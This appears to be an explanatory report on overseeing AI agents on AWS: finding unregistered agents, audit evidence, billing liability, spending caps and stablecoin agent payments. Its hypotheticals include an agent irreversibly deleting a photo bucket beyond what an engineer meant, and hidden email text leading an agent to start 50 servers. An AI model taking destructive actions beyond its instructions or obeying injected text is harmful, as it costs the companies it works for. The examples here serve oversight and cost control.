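AWS (2026) launched AWS Continuum in June as a security service to find and fix risks such as flaws in code. A new part, Continuum for agents, is in gated preview and looks for unknown agents. AWS says it finds agents on AWS, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, including "shadow agents no one registered." It adds those running on Amazon EKS to AWS Agent Registry, the company's catalogue of agents, where their owners can claim them.

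According to AiSeek's *AWS Opens a Gated Preview of Continuum for Agents Across Four Regions* (2026), a second-hand summary of the announcement, customers don't have to tag their agents or change any code. For each agent, Continuum records the model, software framework, tools and identity it uses, then assesses what the agent is for and whether its permissions are too broad. The preview is available in Northern Virginia, Oregon, Frankfurt and Ireland.

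Suppose Continuum finds an agent on EKS that sorts suppliers' emails but has permission to delete any S3 bucket. The security team can look for its owner through the registry and remove that permission. If nobody claims the agent, the team has to decide whether to shut it down, which could stop work that someone depends on. AiSeek reports that Greenlight can also help write rules for agents on AWS. AWS doesn't say that Continuum for agents blocks what it finds. A separate part, Continuum for threats, which is also in gated preview, responds to attacks, and a person has to approve each action at first.

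It is unclear how Continuum recognises an agent. Frequent calls to an AI model would be one sign, but a chatbot or a translation program makes them too. An agent that runs its own copy of an open-weights model might make no calls to a model service. AWS gives no figures for how many agents Continuum misses or how often it mistakes other software for an agent.

Continuum covers less outside AWS. AWS only describes registering agents that run on EKS, so a retailer that finds an unknown agent on Azure would probably have to track down its owner and restrict it with Microsoft's tools. AWS doesn't mention finding agents on laptops, in a company's own data centres or inside other companies' software. An agent like the one on Steele's Mac would probably not appear in the inventory, even if it deletes files on AWS every day. By contrast, AWS says Continuum's penetration tests, which are simulated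 attacks, can cover Oracle's cloud or "anywhere else you deploy".

A company without access to the preview can start looking for agents manually. KBY Technologies recommends listing every program that calls a model through Bedrock, along with its IAM role. That list will include ordinary chatbots and miss agents that call models outside Bedrock, but it may show which programs share a role.

### Whether an action was authorised or correct

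Suppose the investigator learns that Amp deleted the photo bucket on an engineer's behalf. The engineer had asked it to remove unused test buckets, and the agent took the photos for test data. The investigator needs different evidence for each part of this story:

| Question | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Did the agent delete the bucket? | The CloudTrail entry, if the agent's label is reliable |
| Did AWS's rules permit it? | The successful request and the policies in force at the time |
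| Did the engineer ask for it? | The agent's conversation, or a separate record of approval |
| Was it the right bucket? | Information about what the bucket held and who was using it |

The `onBehalfOf` field shows that the agent had credentials tied to the engineer, but it doesn't show that the engineer approved the deletion. AWS permitted the request because the role could delete any bucket, and AWS had no way to detect that the engineer meant only the test buckets.

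Records of permission decisions can fill part of the gap. Ellin's system logs each decision with the identifier of the policy that produced it. An auditor can then see which rule allowed an employee's agent to change an order, but still has to judge whether the rule was sensible and the change was right.

Auditors usually want to know whether a control worked over a whole period. If a retailer requires a manager's approval for refunds over $200, an auditor might select 40 such refunds from the past year and ask to see the approval for each. CloudTrail doesn't record approvals that managers give in chat messages. The auditor also needs a complete list of agents that can issue refunds, because a sample drawn only from known agents would miss refunds issued by an unregistered one.

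AWS Assurance, announced at re:Invent, is supposed to help companies with this kind of audit, but AWS has published very little about it. KBY Technologies found few details in Amazon's news brief and relied on IT Pro's report that the product is meant to help with compliance audits for agents. It is unclear which records Assurance collects, how long it keeps them and which regulations it covers. It is also unclear whether it can gather evidence about agents outside AWS or only organises records that a company already has.

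Assurance might resemble AWS Audit Manager, an older service that automatically collects evidence about whether a company's controls are working and helps manage auditors' reviews. AWS closed Audit Manager to new customers on 30 April 2026, so Assurance may be its replacement, although AWS doesn't appear to have linked the two. The similarly named Assurance Assistant, which AWS (2026) introduced in July, instead answers customers' questions about AWS's own compliance. It can help a retailer assess AWS as a supplier, but it can't show whether the retailer's refund agent followed the rules.

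## How agent usage is billed and capped

An agent that misreads a request can run up charges that the company holding the AWS account has to pay. AWS offers no single limit that covers everything an agent can spend money on.

### Who owes the money

In the Customer Agreement dated 1 June 2026, AWS (2026) makes customers responsible for "all activities that occur under your account", whether or not the customer authorised them. The only exception is for activity that AWS causes by breaching the agreement. A retailer therefore owes the fees if hidden text in an email leads its agent to start 50 servers, or if a thief uses the agent's credentials to do so. AWS may choose to waive such charges, but the agreement doesn't oblige it to.

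The same clause mentions the customer's "agents", in the older legal sense of people or companies that act for someone else. It covers AI agents without naming them, because it applies to all activity in the account. AWS's *What's Changed* (2026) lists the amendments up to June, and none of them concerns AI agents. AWS can change the agreement at any time, so a company should check the current wording.

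The agreement limits each side's liability to what the customer paid over the previous 12 months for the services involved, but this limit doesn't apply to fees. A retailer that normally pays $1,000 a month would owe the full $40,000 if an agent ran up that much in a weekend. The customer must also cover AWS's losses if an outsider brings a claim over activity in the account, for example because an agent broke into another company's system. AWS can suspend the whole account if activity in it poses a security risk, and the customer still owes any fees that build up during the suspension.

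### Whether an agent can open an account

An AWS account needs a valid email address and payment method, and whoever accepts the agreement must be legally able to make contracts. Software can't be a party to a contract, so even if an agent with a browser, a mailbox and a company card could fill in the sign-up form, the person or company behind it would own the account and owe its debts.

The sign-up process is also designed for people. API Evangelist (2026), a critic of how companies publish their APIs, complained in July that getting a credential requires clicking through console screens and proving you are human, and singled out Amazon API Gateway. When an agent uses AWS's command-line program, AWS expects a person to sign in first. The agent can then manage resources on that person's behalf for up to 12 hours, with credentials that change every 15 minutes.

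Once a company has an account, an agent can create more. AWS describes an agent that asks an employee for a name, an email address and the type of account, then creates the account through AWS Control Tower, a service for managing many accounts. The company pays for the new account too, so it should set spending controls when the agent creates the account.

Pulumi, which makes software for managing cloud infrastructure, has a preview feature called *Agent Accounts* that automatically gives an agent without credentials a free temporary account. A person can claim the account later. Pulumi can offer this more easily than AWS because the account is free, whereas an anonymous AWS account could run up a large bill that nobody had agreed to pay.

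AWS Marketplace now has a checkout that doesn't require an AWS account, but it is limited to selected software and to customers in the United States (Haranas, 2026, *AWS Marketplace Lets AI Agents Buy Software*).

### What one task costs

The cost of an agent's task is a sum:

```
cost = input model tokens × input price
     + output model tokens × output price
     + computing + tool calls + memory + data queries
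```

Suppose a retailer's agent takes 20 steps to investigate a fall in sales. Its first request contains 10,000 model tokens of instructions and tool descriptions. At each step, the model writes 500 tokens and the tools return 1,500, so each later request is 2,000 tokens longer than the one before. The table uses the model token prices for Ergo, Amazon's own model. The other prices are illustrative.

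| Part of the bill | Amount used | Price | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input model tokens | 580,000 | $1 per million | 58 cents |
| Output model tokens | 10,000 | $3 per million | 3 cents |
| Computing | 2 minutes of one virtual processor, and 2 GB of memory for 10 minutes | 10 cents per processor-hour, 1 cent per GB-hour | 0.7 cents |
| Tool calls | 60 | 1 cent per 1,000 | 0.1 cents |
| Stored session history | 40 messages | 25 cents per 1,000 | 1 cent |
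| Data queries | 60 queries reading 2 GB each | $5 per terabyte | 60 cents |
| Total | | | $1.23 |

Model tokens and data queries make up almost the whole bill. The server that runs the agent's code costs less than a cent, so a retailer that wants to save money should look first at how much text and data the agent reads.

AWS also charges for web searches through AgentCore after the first 5,000 each month. All the accounts in an organisation share this allowance, so at ten searches per task, a company would use it up after 500 tasks. AgentCore charges for short-term memory as well, which the table lists as stored session history.

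The number of steps has a larger effect than it first appears, because the agent resends its growing history each time. For *n* steps, the input in this example is:

```
input model tokens = 10,000 × n + 2,000 × n × (n − 1) / 2
```

| Steps | Input model tokens | Cost of the model | Cost of the last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 580,000 | $0.61 | 5 cents |
| 40 | 1,960,000 | $2.02 | 9 cents |
| 80 | 7,120,000 | $7.24 | 17 cents |

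Four times as many steps cost almost twelve times as much, so a company can infer little about the price of a task from the price per token. Le Fil IA's *Gérer les coûts d'Amazon Bedrock de bout en bout* (2026), an AI-written summary of an AWS guide, reports that an agent's consumption depends on its autonomy and context size, not on how often people use it. AWS advises customers to measure their own agents instead of relying on published averages.

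A company can slow this growth by shortening old tool results or by starting a new session for each part of a job. Ryan Ries of Mission Cloud, an AWS partner, says prompt caching can cut the cost of repeated system prompts by up to 90% on supported models (quoted in Haranas, 2026, *Amazon Bedrock ‘Economics’ And AWS Cost Savings Fueling AI Workloads*). In the 40-step task, a 90% discount on the opening 10,000 tokens on every step after the first would save 35 cents, or about 17% of the model's cost. The growing history accounts for most of the remaining cost, so caching it too would save much more.

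### Paying for computing by use or with a baseline

By default, AgentCore Runtime charges for the processor time and memory an agent uses. On V2 of the platform, customers can instead commit to a baseline of 0.25 to 2 virtual processors and 1 to 8 GB of memory. The agent can use up to four times its baseline when busy. AWS charges for the baseline until the session ends, and for any extra use by the second, both at a lower rate than the default.

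For processor time, the two bills are:

```
by consumption  = default rate × total use
with a baseline = committed rate × (baseline × session length
                                    + use above the baseline)
```

If the agent never exceeds its baseline, the commitment saves money when average use divided by the baseline is greater than the committed rate divided by the default rate. With a 20% discount, the agent must use more than 80% of its baseline on average. The same calculation applies to memory, where the commitment often saves money because an agent's program stays in memory while it waits for the model.

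The next table compares two agents in hour-long sessions. Both have a baseline of 0.25 processors and 1 GB, use the whole gigabyte throughout, and run their code on one full processor. The table uses the illustrative rates from the bill above and an assumed discount of 20%, since AWS's notes don't give a figure.

| | Agent that mostly waits | Busy agent |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent running code | 6 minutes | 36 minutes |
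| Processor-hours used | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Processor-hours charged with a baseline | 0.325 | 0.7 |
| Cost by consumption | 2.0 cents | 7.0 cents |
| Cost with a baseline | 3.4 cents | 6.4 cents |

At these rates, the baseline becomes cheaper once the agent runs code for more than 27 minutes of the hour. Most agents that answer customers' questions would fall well short of that, because they spend their time waiting for the model or the customer. A coding agent that compiles and tests software might exceed it. AWS also charges for the baseline while a finished session sits idle, so ending sessions promptly saves money.

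The difference is about 1.4 cents per session, or $1,400 over 100,000 sessions of the waiting agent. But a single unnecessary step near the end of a long task can cost more than an hour of processor time.

### Dollar limits in Bedrock Gateway

Garman told the keynote audience that customers had paused promising agent projects because they couldn't be confident about costs (Goldstuck, 2026, *Curbing runaway cost of AI agents*). AWS's answer is Bedrock Gateway, which limits the models people and programs can use and the dollars they can spend on them. It is a different product from AgentCore Gateway.

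According to EconoTimes' *AWS Expands Bedrock With Access Controls* (2026), Bedrock Gateway is in gated preview. It works with IAM and with outside sign-in services such as Okta and Microsoft Entra ID, so a company can use the groups it already has. A request would go through the gateway roughly like this:

1. An administrator allows the refund agent to use two models and gives it $500 a month.
2. The agent sends a request to one of those models.
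3. The gateway identifies the agent and checks its permissions and budget.
4. If the agent has money left, the gateway forwards the request. If it has reached its limit, the gateway can refuse before the request reaches the model, so the refused request uses no model tokens.
5. The cost appears in the company's spending records within minutes, sorted by model, provider and user or application.

Administrators can choose an alert instead of a block. They can also set different limits for different groups, such as a higher limit for research staff than for accountants (Kelly, 2026, *AWS eyes AI cost savings with new cost controls*). The gateway also covers models outside AWS, including those a company runs itself. Otherwise, an agent that reached its limit on one provider's model could switch to another's.

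The limit, like Greenlight's checks, applies only to requests that pass through the gateway. The company therefore has to remove any keys the agent holds for model providers' own APIs and use IAM to block direct calls to Bedrock.

### Customers outside the preview

Before December, companies had to build dollar limits themselves. *How to enforce per-user spending limits on Amazon Bedrock*, a July guide on AWS re:Post, describes two ways. One reads AWS's billing records, which gives exact costs after about an hour. The other reads the log of model requests, which is nearly immediate but costs about $15.50 a month to run, compared with $3.50 for the first. Both block a user through IAM once the user reaches the limit.

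Jamf, which makes software for managing Apple devices, built a similar system after giving its engineers broad access to Bedrock. AWS's *Tokenomics at scale* describes how Jamf's system calculates each engineer's spending and tightens their permissions in stages, without interrupting sessions in progress.

Companies that use Anthropic's Claude Code or Claude Desktop have a simpler option. InfoQ's *AWS Ships Claude Apps Gateway as Self-Hosted Control Plane for Claude Code* (2026) describes a gateway that companies run themselves to manage access, costs and rules for both programs. AWS says the gateway can set daily, weekly and monthly spending limits for an organisation, a group or one user.

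Bedrock's own quotas limit how fast a customer can spend, but not the total. AWS's *Quotas for the bedrock-runtime endpoint* lists them in model tokens per minute. With a quota of one million input tokens a minute at Ergo's price, an agent stuck in a loop could still spend $60 an hour, or $1,440 a day.

### Simultaneous requests and unfinished tasks

A gateway can't calculate the exact cost of a request until the model has finished its answer, so a dollar limit is harder to enforce when an agent sends many requests at once.

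Suppose an agent has 80 cents left and sends 50 requests together. Each contains 40,000 input tokens, which cost 4 cents at Ergo's price, and leads to an answer of 8,000 tokens, which costs 2.4 cents. The result depends on what the gateway counts before it forwards each request:

| What the gateway counts in advance | Requests it forwards | Amount spent |
|---|---|---|
| Only requests that have already finished | 50 | $3.20 |
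| The input of each new request | 20 | $1.28 |
| The input and the longest answer allowed, here 8,000 tokens | 12 | $0.77 |

AWS hasn't explained which method Bedrock Gateway uses. The closest evidence is the rate limits AWS added to AgentCore Gateway in August. According to *Configure rate limits for AI traffic on AgentCore gateway*, that gateway deducts an estimate of the input tokens before a call, then corrects the deduction to match actual use. If Bedrock Gateway does the same with dollars, a burst of requests could exceed the limit by the cost of their answers. Developers can limit the overrun by setting a maximum answer length. The third method stays within the budget but may refuse requests the company could have afforded, because most answers are shorter than the maximum.

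A hard limit can also stop a task halfway. For example, the refund agent might return a customer's money but run out of budget before it records the refund. The gateway then rejects the agent's next request to the model, and the agent stops. If another agent picks up the case the next day, it may find no record of the refund and pay again.

The retailer can avoid this by having a fixed workflow return the money and record the refund together, so that neither step depends on another request to the model. It can also set an alert at 80% of the budget and stop assigning new tasks at that point, which leaves money to finish the ones in progress. An agent that is given its remaining budget could skip tasks it can't afford to finish, but a company shouldn't rely on the model to do this.

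Agents also need to recognise when they have reached a spending limit. Kamino (2026) tested AgentCore Gateway's limits in *I tried out the rate limiting feature added to AgentCore Gateway* and found that refused calls returned error 429, the standard web code for too many requests. Many programs respond by waiting a few seconds and trying again. This works for a per-minute limit, but an agent that has spent its monthly budget could keep retrying for days.

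### Smart routing and the 50% saving

Smart routing, also in gated preview, picks a model for each request, sending difficult questions to a powerful model and easy ones to a cheaper model. In Goldstuck's example, an agent uses an expensive model to diagnose a software fault and a cheap one to make the routine changes that fix it. 何 (2026) reports in *AWS 推出全新 AI 控管功能* that the choice also depends on the customer's quality target and budget.

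AWS claims savings of up to 50% on inference compared with using the strongest model for every request. The test reportedly compared models from the same family and found savings of 40% to 50%. Few careful customers would use the strongest model for everything, so many would save less.

Suppose a request costs 10 cents on the strong model and 2 cents on the cheap one. To halve the cost, smart routing would have to send 62.5% of requests to the cheap model:

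| Customer's current practice | Current cost of 100 requests | Cost with smart routing | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model for everything | $10 | $5 | 50% less |
| Cheap model for half the requests | $6 | $5 | 17% less |
| Cheap model for everything | $2 | $5 | 150% more |

The last customer might still benefit even if the cheap model often fails, because the relevant measure is the cost of each task the agent completes correctly. If routing cuts the cost of an attempt from $2 to $1 but lowers the success rate from 90% to 60%, the cost per success falls 25%, from $2.22 to $1.67, excluding the cost of finding and fixing the extra failures. AWS has begun to make this argument. *AWS shifts AI cost conversation from tokens to tasks* (Page, 2026) quotes Pip Gilbert, who runs AWS's partner business in Australia and New Zealand, describing "a shift from token economics to task economics".

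Smart routing is also harder on long tasks, because one model can't use a prompt cache built for another. If the router switches models at step 30, the new model has to process the whole history at full price. Switching back and forth could use up much of the saving, unless the router takes the cache into account.

Customers can try the feature in shadow mode, which compares its choices with their real traffic before they turn it on. EconoTimes reports that using the feature requires a small code change. Shadow mode should show how much money a company would save by routing, but the company also needs to run a sample of its tasks on the cheaper models and check the results.

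### The rest of the account

Bedrock Gateway limits only what customers spend on models. In the investigation of falling sales, models accounted for 61 cents of the $1.23. The limit doesn't cover the 60 cents for data queries, and it wouldn't cover any servers or storage that an agent created.

AWS has no hard spending limit for a whole account, as *How to Cap AWS Spending When AWS Has No Hard Limit*, published on 4 December by the cloud consultancy Convective, explains. The article cites AWS's documentation on the main alternative, AWS Budgets, which alerts customers when spending passes an amount they set. But AWS updates the spending figures at most three times a day, usually 8 to 12 hours apart. If a coding agent starts 20 servers that cost $10 an hour each, the company could owe $2,400 after 12 hours, before the alert arrives.

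Budgets can also automatically attach an IAM policy or an organisation policy that denies new resources, or stop particular EC2 servers and databases. These actions depend on the same delayed figures. Denying new servers doesn't turn off the ones already running, and an action that stops servers listed in advance may miss those an agent has just created. From an organisation's management account, Budgets can apply a policy to another account but can't stop that account's servers.

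Convective recommends giving each experiment with agents its own account, with an automatic block on new resources once the budget runs out. For live systems, it prefers that a person approve the block, because an automatic cost control could shut down a shop's website. It also suggests denying access to Regions the company doesn't use, since thieves often start servers in Regions nobody monitors. AWS publishes a free tool that stops labelled servers and databases when spending passes a threshold, but storage and network charges can continue.

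Permissions are a more dependable limit than any of these, because they apply before the agent spends anything. An agent that only answers questions doesn't need to create servers. If its role doesn't allow it to create them, it can only run up charges for model tokens, queries and its own session.

### Finding what one agent spent

When several teams use Bedrock in one account, the bill may combine their costs in a single line. AWS now lets customers record which IAM user or role made each request and see the cost in their billing reports. A company has to turn this on first, and can then label its roles by team or application to group the costs.

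The billing report shows one agent's spending only if that agent has its own role. If a retailer's three agents share a role and spend $900 in a month, the report shows $900 for the role and doesn't divide it among them. With separate roles, the retailer could see if one agent's bill had tripled.

In another method, a company labels inference profiles, which are named routes to a model. AWS re:Post's *Governing Amazon Bedrock Costs* describes assigning these profiles to teams and users, attaching a budget with several levels of alert, and adding a small program that blocks further requests once spending reaches the limit. The company has to make sure each agent uses the right profile. For customers in the preview, Bedrock Gateway also estimates the cost of each AgentCore agent and session, which would help a developer find a rare conversation that went wrong.

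These methods cover only an agent's use of models, not its full cost. Athena charges separately for the agent's queries, and a server the agent created appears under EC2. A company that needs the full cost can run the agent in a separate AWS account, where the whole bill is for that agent.

### Evidence of runaway bills

Surveys suggest that AI often costs more than companies expect. The data company Cloudera found that 89% of companies had scaled back or redesigned AI projects because of cost, 何 writes. In a McKinsey survey from May 2026, 93% of respondents had exceeded their planned AI spending, according to Page. Both figures cover AI in general, and a company can exceed its budget simply because more employees find the tools useful. There appears to be no well-documented public case, with the amount and the cause, of a single agent running up a huge AWS bill.

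The closest example is a demonstration in AWS re:Post's *Real time spend governance for Amazon Bedrock with an autonomous spend agent*, in which costs triple because a search agent gets stuck in a loop and makes 22 tool calls per request instead of the usual three. A second agent traces the increase to the search agent's role and recommends blocking it, but a person has to approve the block.

Such loops are hard to catch, according to an AWS post on new AgentCore features, because every request in one can be legitimate and only the pattern shows that something is wrong. The cost grows faster than the number of calls. With the context sizes and prices from the sales example, and if the model runs once per tool call, three tool calls cost about 4 cents and 22 cost about 72 cents. A limit of ten tool calls per request would stop the loop at about 21 cents, and developers can set one without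 waiting for Bedrock Gateway.

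## Agents that pay for outside services

When an agent buys a report from another business, it sends the money immediately, perhaps to a seller nobody at its company has heard of. If the agent starts too many servers on AWS, the charge goes on the company's existing bill. The company pays that bill later, under terms it has accepted, and can ask AWS to waive a mistaken charge. The dollar caps in Bedrock Gateway apply to spending on models, so they don't limit purchases from other businesses.

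### Why card checkouts suit agents badly

Online checkouts are designed for people, who can type in a card number and often confirm the payment with a code from the bank. An agent with the card number could try to fill in the form, but if someone manipulated the agent, it could also use the number at any other shop. Many data services also require customers to open an account and get an API key before their first request, so a developer whose agent needs twenty such services has to set up twenty accounts and pay twenty bills.

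Card companies' minimum fees are a further problem for small payments. If a card processor charges 30 cents plus 3% of the price, the fee on a $50 purchase is $1.80, but the fee on an 8-cent purchase is slightly over 30 cents, almost four times the price. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore payments* cites these fees as a main reason to use another payment method, since agents often pay less than a dollar, and sometimes a fraction of a cent.

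AgentCore payments instead uses stablecoins, digital tokens designed to keep the value of an ordinary currency. The main one here is USDC, worth about one US dollar. A blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together, records who holds the tokens. The owner's wallet contains the secret key needed to sign a transfer. AWS launched the service in preview in May 2026 and announced its full release on 18 August (*AgentCore payments is now generally available in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, 2026).

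### One purchase from start to finish

A developer first connects AgentCore to a wallet provider, either the cryptocurrency company Coinbase or Privy, which is owned by the payments company Stripe. A person then adds USDC to the wallet, for example by buying it with a card, and gives the agent permission to sign payments. One card purchase can fund hundreds of small payments. Finally, the developer's software opens a payment session, which has an expiry time and can have a spending limit.

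Suppose the retailer's agent, still investigating the faulty pans, needs the supplier's safety record, which a data company sells for 8 cents. The agent's session lasts 60 minutes and has a $1 spending limit, and the agent has already spent 85 cents.

1. The agent requests the safety record from the data company's API.
2. The API returns "402 Payment Required", a standard web code like the 404 for a missing page. The response includes the price and the seller's wallet address.
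3. The agent's software sends these terms to AgentCore, along with the numbers of its session and wallet.
4. AgentCore checks that the session hasn't expired and that the payment fits the limit. The total would be 93 cents, so it does.
5. AgentCore instructs the wallet provider to sign the payment, using a temporary token. The agent never sees the wallet's credentials.
6. AgentCore returns the signed proof, and the agent repeats its request with the proof attached.
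7. A payment service called a facilitator checks the signature and transfers the 8 cents on the blockchain. The seller sends the safety record.

If the agent then tries to buy a second record for 8 cents, the total would reach $1.01, so AgentCore rejects the payment before the wallet signs it. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore payments is now generally available*, this check runs outside the model. If the wallet fails to sign an approved payment, AgentCore doesn't count the amount against the limit.

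The retailer also pays a wallet fee on the 8-cent purchase. AWS Marketplace's *Coinbase Wallets for AgentCore Payments* lists a price of half a cent for each wallet operation, such as creating a wallet or signing a payment. If the purchase counts as one operation, the total is 8.5 cents, plus any AgentCore charges. The wallet fee adds about 6% to the price, far less than a card would, but it would be five times the price of an API call that costs a tenth of a cent. Coinbase's free tier may cover small numbers of payments. Beyond that, an agent that makes thousands of very cheap calls would pay less in fees with a seller that charges for them in batches.

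### Fixed prices, ceilings and a second protocol

The exchange above follows x402, an open protocol that Coinbase developed and named after the 402 code. It has two pricing schemes. With `exact`, the agent agrees to a fixed price before it receives anything, which suits a report or an article. With `upto`, which AgentCore has supported since August, the agent agrees to a maximum and the seller charges for actual use.

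The second scheme suits AI models, whose charges depend on the length of the answer. For example, the agent might authorise up to 10 cents for a question, and the seller might count the model tokens and charge 3 cents. The buyer has to trust the seller's count, because the signed authorisation would let the seller overstate it and take the full 10 cents. The agent should therefore set the ceiling close to the cost it expects.

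AgentCore also supports the Machine Payments Protocol (MPP), which Stripe wrote with Tempo, a company that runs a blockchain for payments. The seller again returns a 402 response, but puts its terms in the part of the message that websites normally use to ask for a password. The agent's software forwards those terms unchanged, and AgentCore checks the budget and has the wallet sign. The agent then repeats its request with the resulting credential. An agent connected to AgentCore payments can therefore buy from sellers that use either protocol, although the choice of wallet affects which blockchains it can pay on.

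### What Coinbase and Stripe do

Coinbase supplies wallets, and its facilitator verifies and settles every x402 payment made through its AgentCore connection. Coinbase says settlement takes about 200 milliseconds, according to TechInformed's *AWS lets AI agents pay through Stripe and Coinbase*. It also runs the x402 Bazaar, a catalogue of paid services that agents can search through AgentCore Gateway. Coinbase's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* says the catalogue has more than 23,000 entries and warns that the company can't guarantee that any of them works or gives correct answers. Coinbase staff have reviewed some entries by hand, and those appear higher in search results.

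Stripe has a narrower role through Privy, which it bought in 2025 and which supplies the wallet that holds a user's stablecoins. According to Privy's *AgentCore payments*, AWS handles the spending limits and payment records.

According to AWS's *Fund the wallet and grant agent permissions*, users of a Coinbase wallet choose how long the agent may sign payments, from 7 to 90 days, with 30 as the default. With a Privy wallet, the permission lasts until the user withdraws it, so a test agent that the retailer forgets about would keep its permission indefinitely.

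A company also has to protect the credentials that connect AgentCore to the wallet. Coinbase says these credentials can also be used to send money directly, outside the x402 process. Anyone who obtains them could bypass AgentCore's session limits.

### Finding and buying products in AWS Marketplace

In November 2026, AWS added a Marketplace connector to AgentCore Gateway. It gives an agent three tools for searching listings, reading a listing's details, and finding the web address and payment terms for calling a product. The search returns only products that accept x402. All three tools are read-only, so an agent can't use them to buy a product.

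To make purchases, agents need a second connector, part of AgentCore payments, which AWS announced at re:Invent. Haranas reports that agents can use the connector to buy software, data and other selected products, and that AWS adds the charges to the customer's existing bill. The retailer doesn't need to fund a wallet for those purchases, and its finance team can track them with the budgets and reports it already uses. Sellers have to register with the Marketplace, pass its usual review and add AWS's x402 software to their products. These requirements give buyers some protection against anonymous sellers, but AWS doesn't guarantee that sellers describe their products accurately.

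The Marketplace also helps agents choose ordinary software subscriptions (Shao, 2026, *AWS Marketplace lets AI agents buy software autonomously*). Suppose a product manager asks an agent to build a website that needs a sign-in service. The agent can compare services, start a free trial and perhaps pay for a month, so it can test a working version without waiting for approval. The company sets a budget and decides which purchases a person must approve. Matt Yanchyshyn, who runs the Marketplace, told Shao that the buyer is responsible for these limits.

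A low-priced service can still be risky. A sign-in service might cost $20 a month and handle every customer's password. Companies normally check a supplier's security before sharing data like that, and the review usually takes eight to ten weeks, according to an AWS executive quoted by Haranas. Adam Markowitz, who runs the compliance company Drata, told Shao that an AI agent can cut the exchange of documents and questions from weeks to minutes, a service Drata sells. A person still has to decide whether the answers are good enough. The retailer could let an agent test a product with made-up customer data but require a security review before the agent uses real data.

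### Charges on the AWS bill and payments from a wallet

One task can produce charges in several places:

| Charge | How the company pays |
|---|---|
| Model tokens, computing and AgentCore fees | AWS bill |
| Coinbase wallet operations | AWS bill, through a Marketplace subscription that AWS requires |
| Any fees for a Privy wallet | Under the company's arrangement with Privy |
| Services bought with a Coinbase or Privy wallet | USDC from the wallet |
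| Products bought through the Marketplace payment connector | AWS bill |

In the example, the half-cent fee appears on the retailer's AWS bill, but the 8 cents for the safety record does not. A company that runs an agent in a separate AWS account to track its full cost therefore has to add the wallet's payments to that account's bill. AgentCore logs these payments, and its dashboards show the average payment and the share that succeed.

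One advantage of paying from a wallet rather than through the AWS account is that an agent can't spend more than the wallet holds. A session limit covers only one session, so if the retailer's agents run 500 sessions a day with a limit of $1 each, they could spend $500 a day without breaking any limit. If they all share a wallet containing $50, they have to stop at $50. The session limit is also optional, according to AWS's *Process a payment*, so a developer who leaves it out relies on the wallet's balance and the expiry time.

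### The study of payments on Base

Blockchain records are public, so anyone can count x402 payments. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) counted those made on Base, a blockchain that Coinbase launched, over the 280 days from 17 September 2025 to 23 June 2026. That period ended eight weeks before AgentCore payments became generally available, so the results are better evidence about x402 than about AWS's customers.

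The blockchain doesn't label payments as x402. The researchers therefore counted USDC transfers that met two conditions: the payer had authorised the transfer with a signature of the kind x402 uses, and one of 30 known facilitators had submitted it. They found 136,708,672 payments, or settlements, worth $44,121,383.81. The average was:

```
$44,121,383.81 ÷ 136,708,672 = $0.323, or about 32 cents
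```

This looks like a busy market for small purchases. To find out who was paying whom, the researchers traced where each wallet's money came from and where it went. They grouped wallets that shared an unusual source of funds or had suspiciously similar addresses, then sorted the payments into three categories. The averages in the last column are calculated from their totals.

| Category | Share of payments | Value | Average payment |
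|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious: a wallet paid itself, or the money never left a closed group | 21.20% | $23.9 million | 82 cents |
| Internal: payer and recipient belonged to the same linked group | 63.78% | $7.4 million | 9 cents |
| Unattributed: the money reached someone outside any group the researchers identified | 15.02% | $12.8 million | 63 cents |

Most of the fictitious payments came from three wallets that paid themselves about 27 million times in November 2025. All three stopped within two seconds of each other. In the largest internal group, one source sent 337 wallets $40 or $50 each. Those wallets made 31.5 million payments to one address, which sent 98% of the money back to the source.

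Such payments cost the payer almost nothing because facilitators cover the blockchain's fees. Ling and colleagues estimate that the fees for all 137 million payments totaled about $355,000. Public rankings of x402 services count completed payments, so an operator can raise its ranking by circulating the same money repeatedly. Payments fell sharply when the largest facilitator began charging for each one on 1 January 2026. Some of the biggest groups were also winding down that month, so the new charge may explain only part of the fall.

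The researchers don't accuse the internal groups of fraud, because a company that manages wallets for thousands of real users might fund them all from one account and produce a similar pattern. The study therefore gives a range for genuine trade. The upper bound is $20.3 million, the amount that wasn't provably fictitious. The lower bound is $187,861.35, less than half of 1% of the total. This is the amount that demonstrably went from a payer outside the linked groups to a seller in Coinbase's catalogue. Some of the rest may have gone to real services that the catalogue doesn't list.

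Even a genuine payment doesn't prove that the buyer received anything. The blockchain records the 8 cents moving from the retailer's wallet to the data company's, but the request and the safety record travel over the ordinary web, so a payment for an empty file would look identical on the blockchain.

The records don't show whether the buyer was an agent either, since a person, a fixed script and an AI agent can all sign from the same kind of wallet. Wallets that paid advertised services were active mainly at certain hours, while those in the fictitious category were active almost evenly around the clock. This difference hints that people started many of the more credible purchases, but they could have been buying for themselves or giving work to agents.

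A better measure of agents' spending would combine payment records with sellers' records of what they delivered. AWS could publish part of this for its own customers, since AgentCore has data on which sessions made payments. AWS would still need sellers or buyers to confirm delivery.

### Refunds, fraud and bad purchases within the budget

If the data company takes the 8 cents and returns an error, the retailer can't ask its bank to reverse the USDC transfer as it could a card charge. It depends on the seller to send the money back. AWS doesn't hold the funds, and under its documentation customers are "solely responsible for any transactions, disputes, or payments liability". Coinbase handles disputes about its half-cent wallet fee, but not about the 8-cent purchase.

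Few companies would spend an employee's time recovering 8 cents, so a dishonest seller could make $8,000 by selling 100,000 empty reports at that price to many different buyers. A false report can do more damage than an empty one, because the agent may act on it. If the safety record wrongly clears the supplier, the retailer might order another 5,000 pans.

Agents also have trouble judging sellers from a catalogue. In June 2026, Ling and colleagues found that two sources had supplied 77% of the Base listings in Coinbase's Bazaar but had together earned only about $2,234. They also sent one request to each of the 910 sites listed there, and only 52% responded with a valid demand for payment. Sellers had barely begun to use the `upto` scheme, and the addresses that offered it had earned at most $1,041 in total. In August, AWS narrowed the Bazaar listings it shows to agents, choosing them by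 signs such as availability and the quality of their descriptions. This should remove many dead listings, but a fraudster can still pass these checks by writing a good description and keeping a site running.

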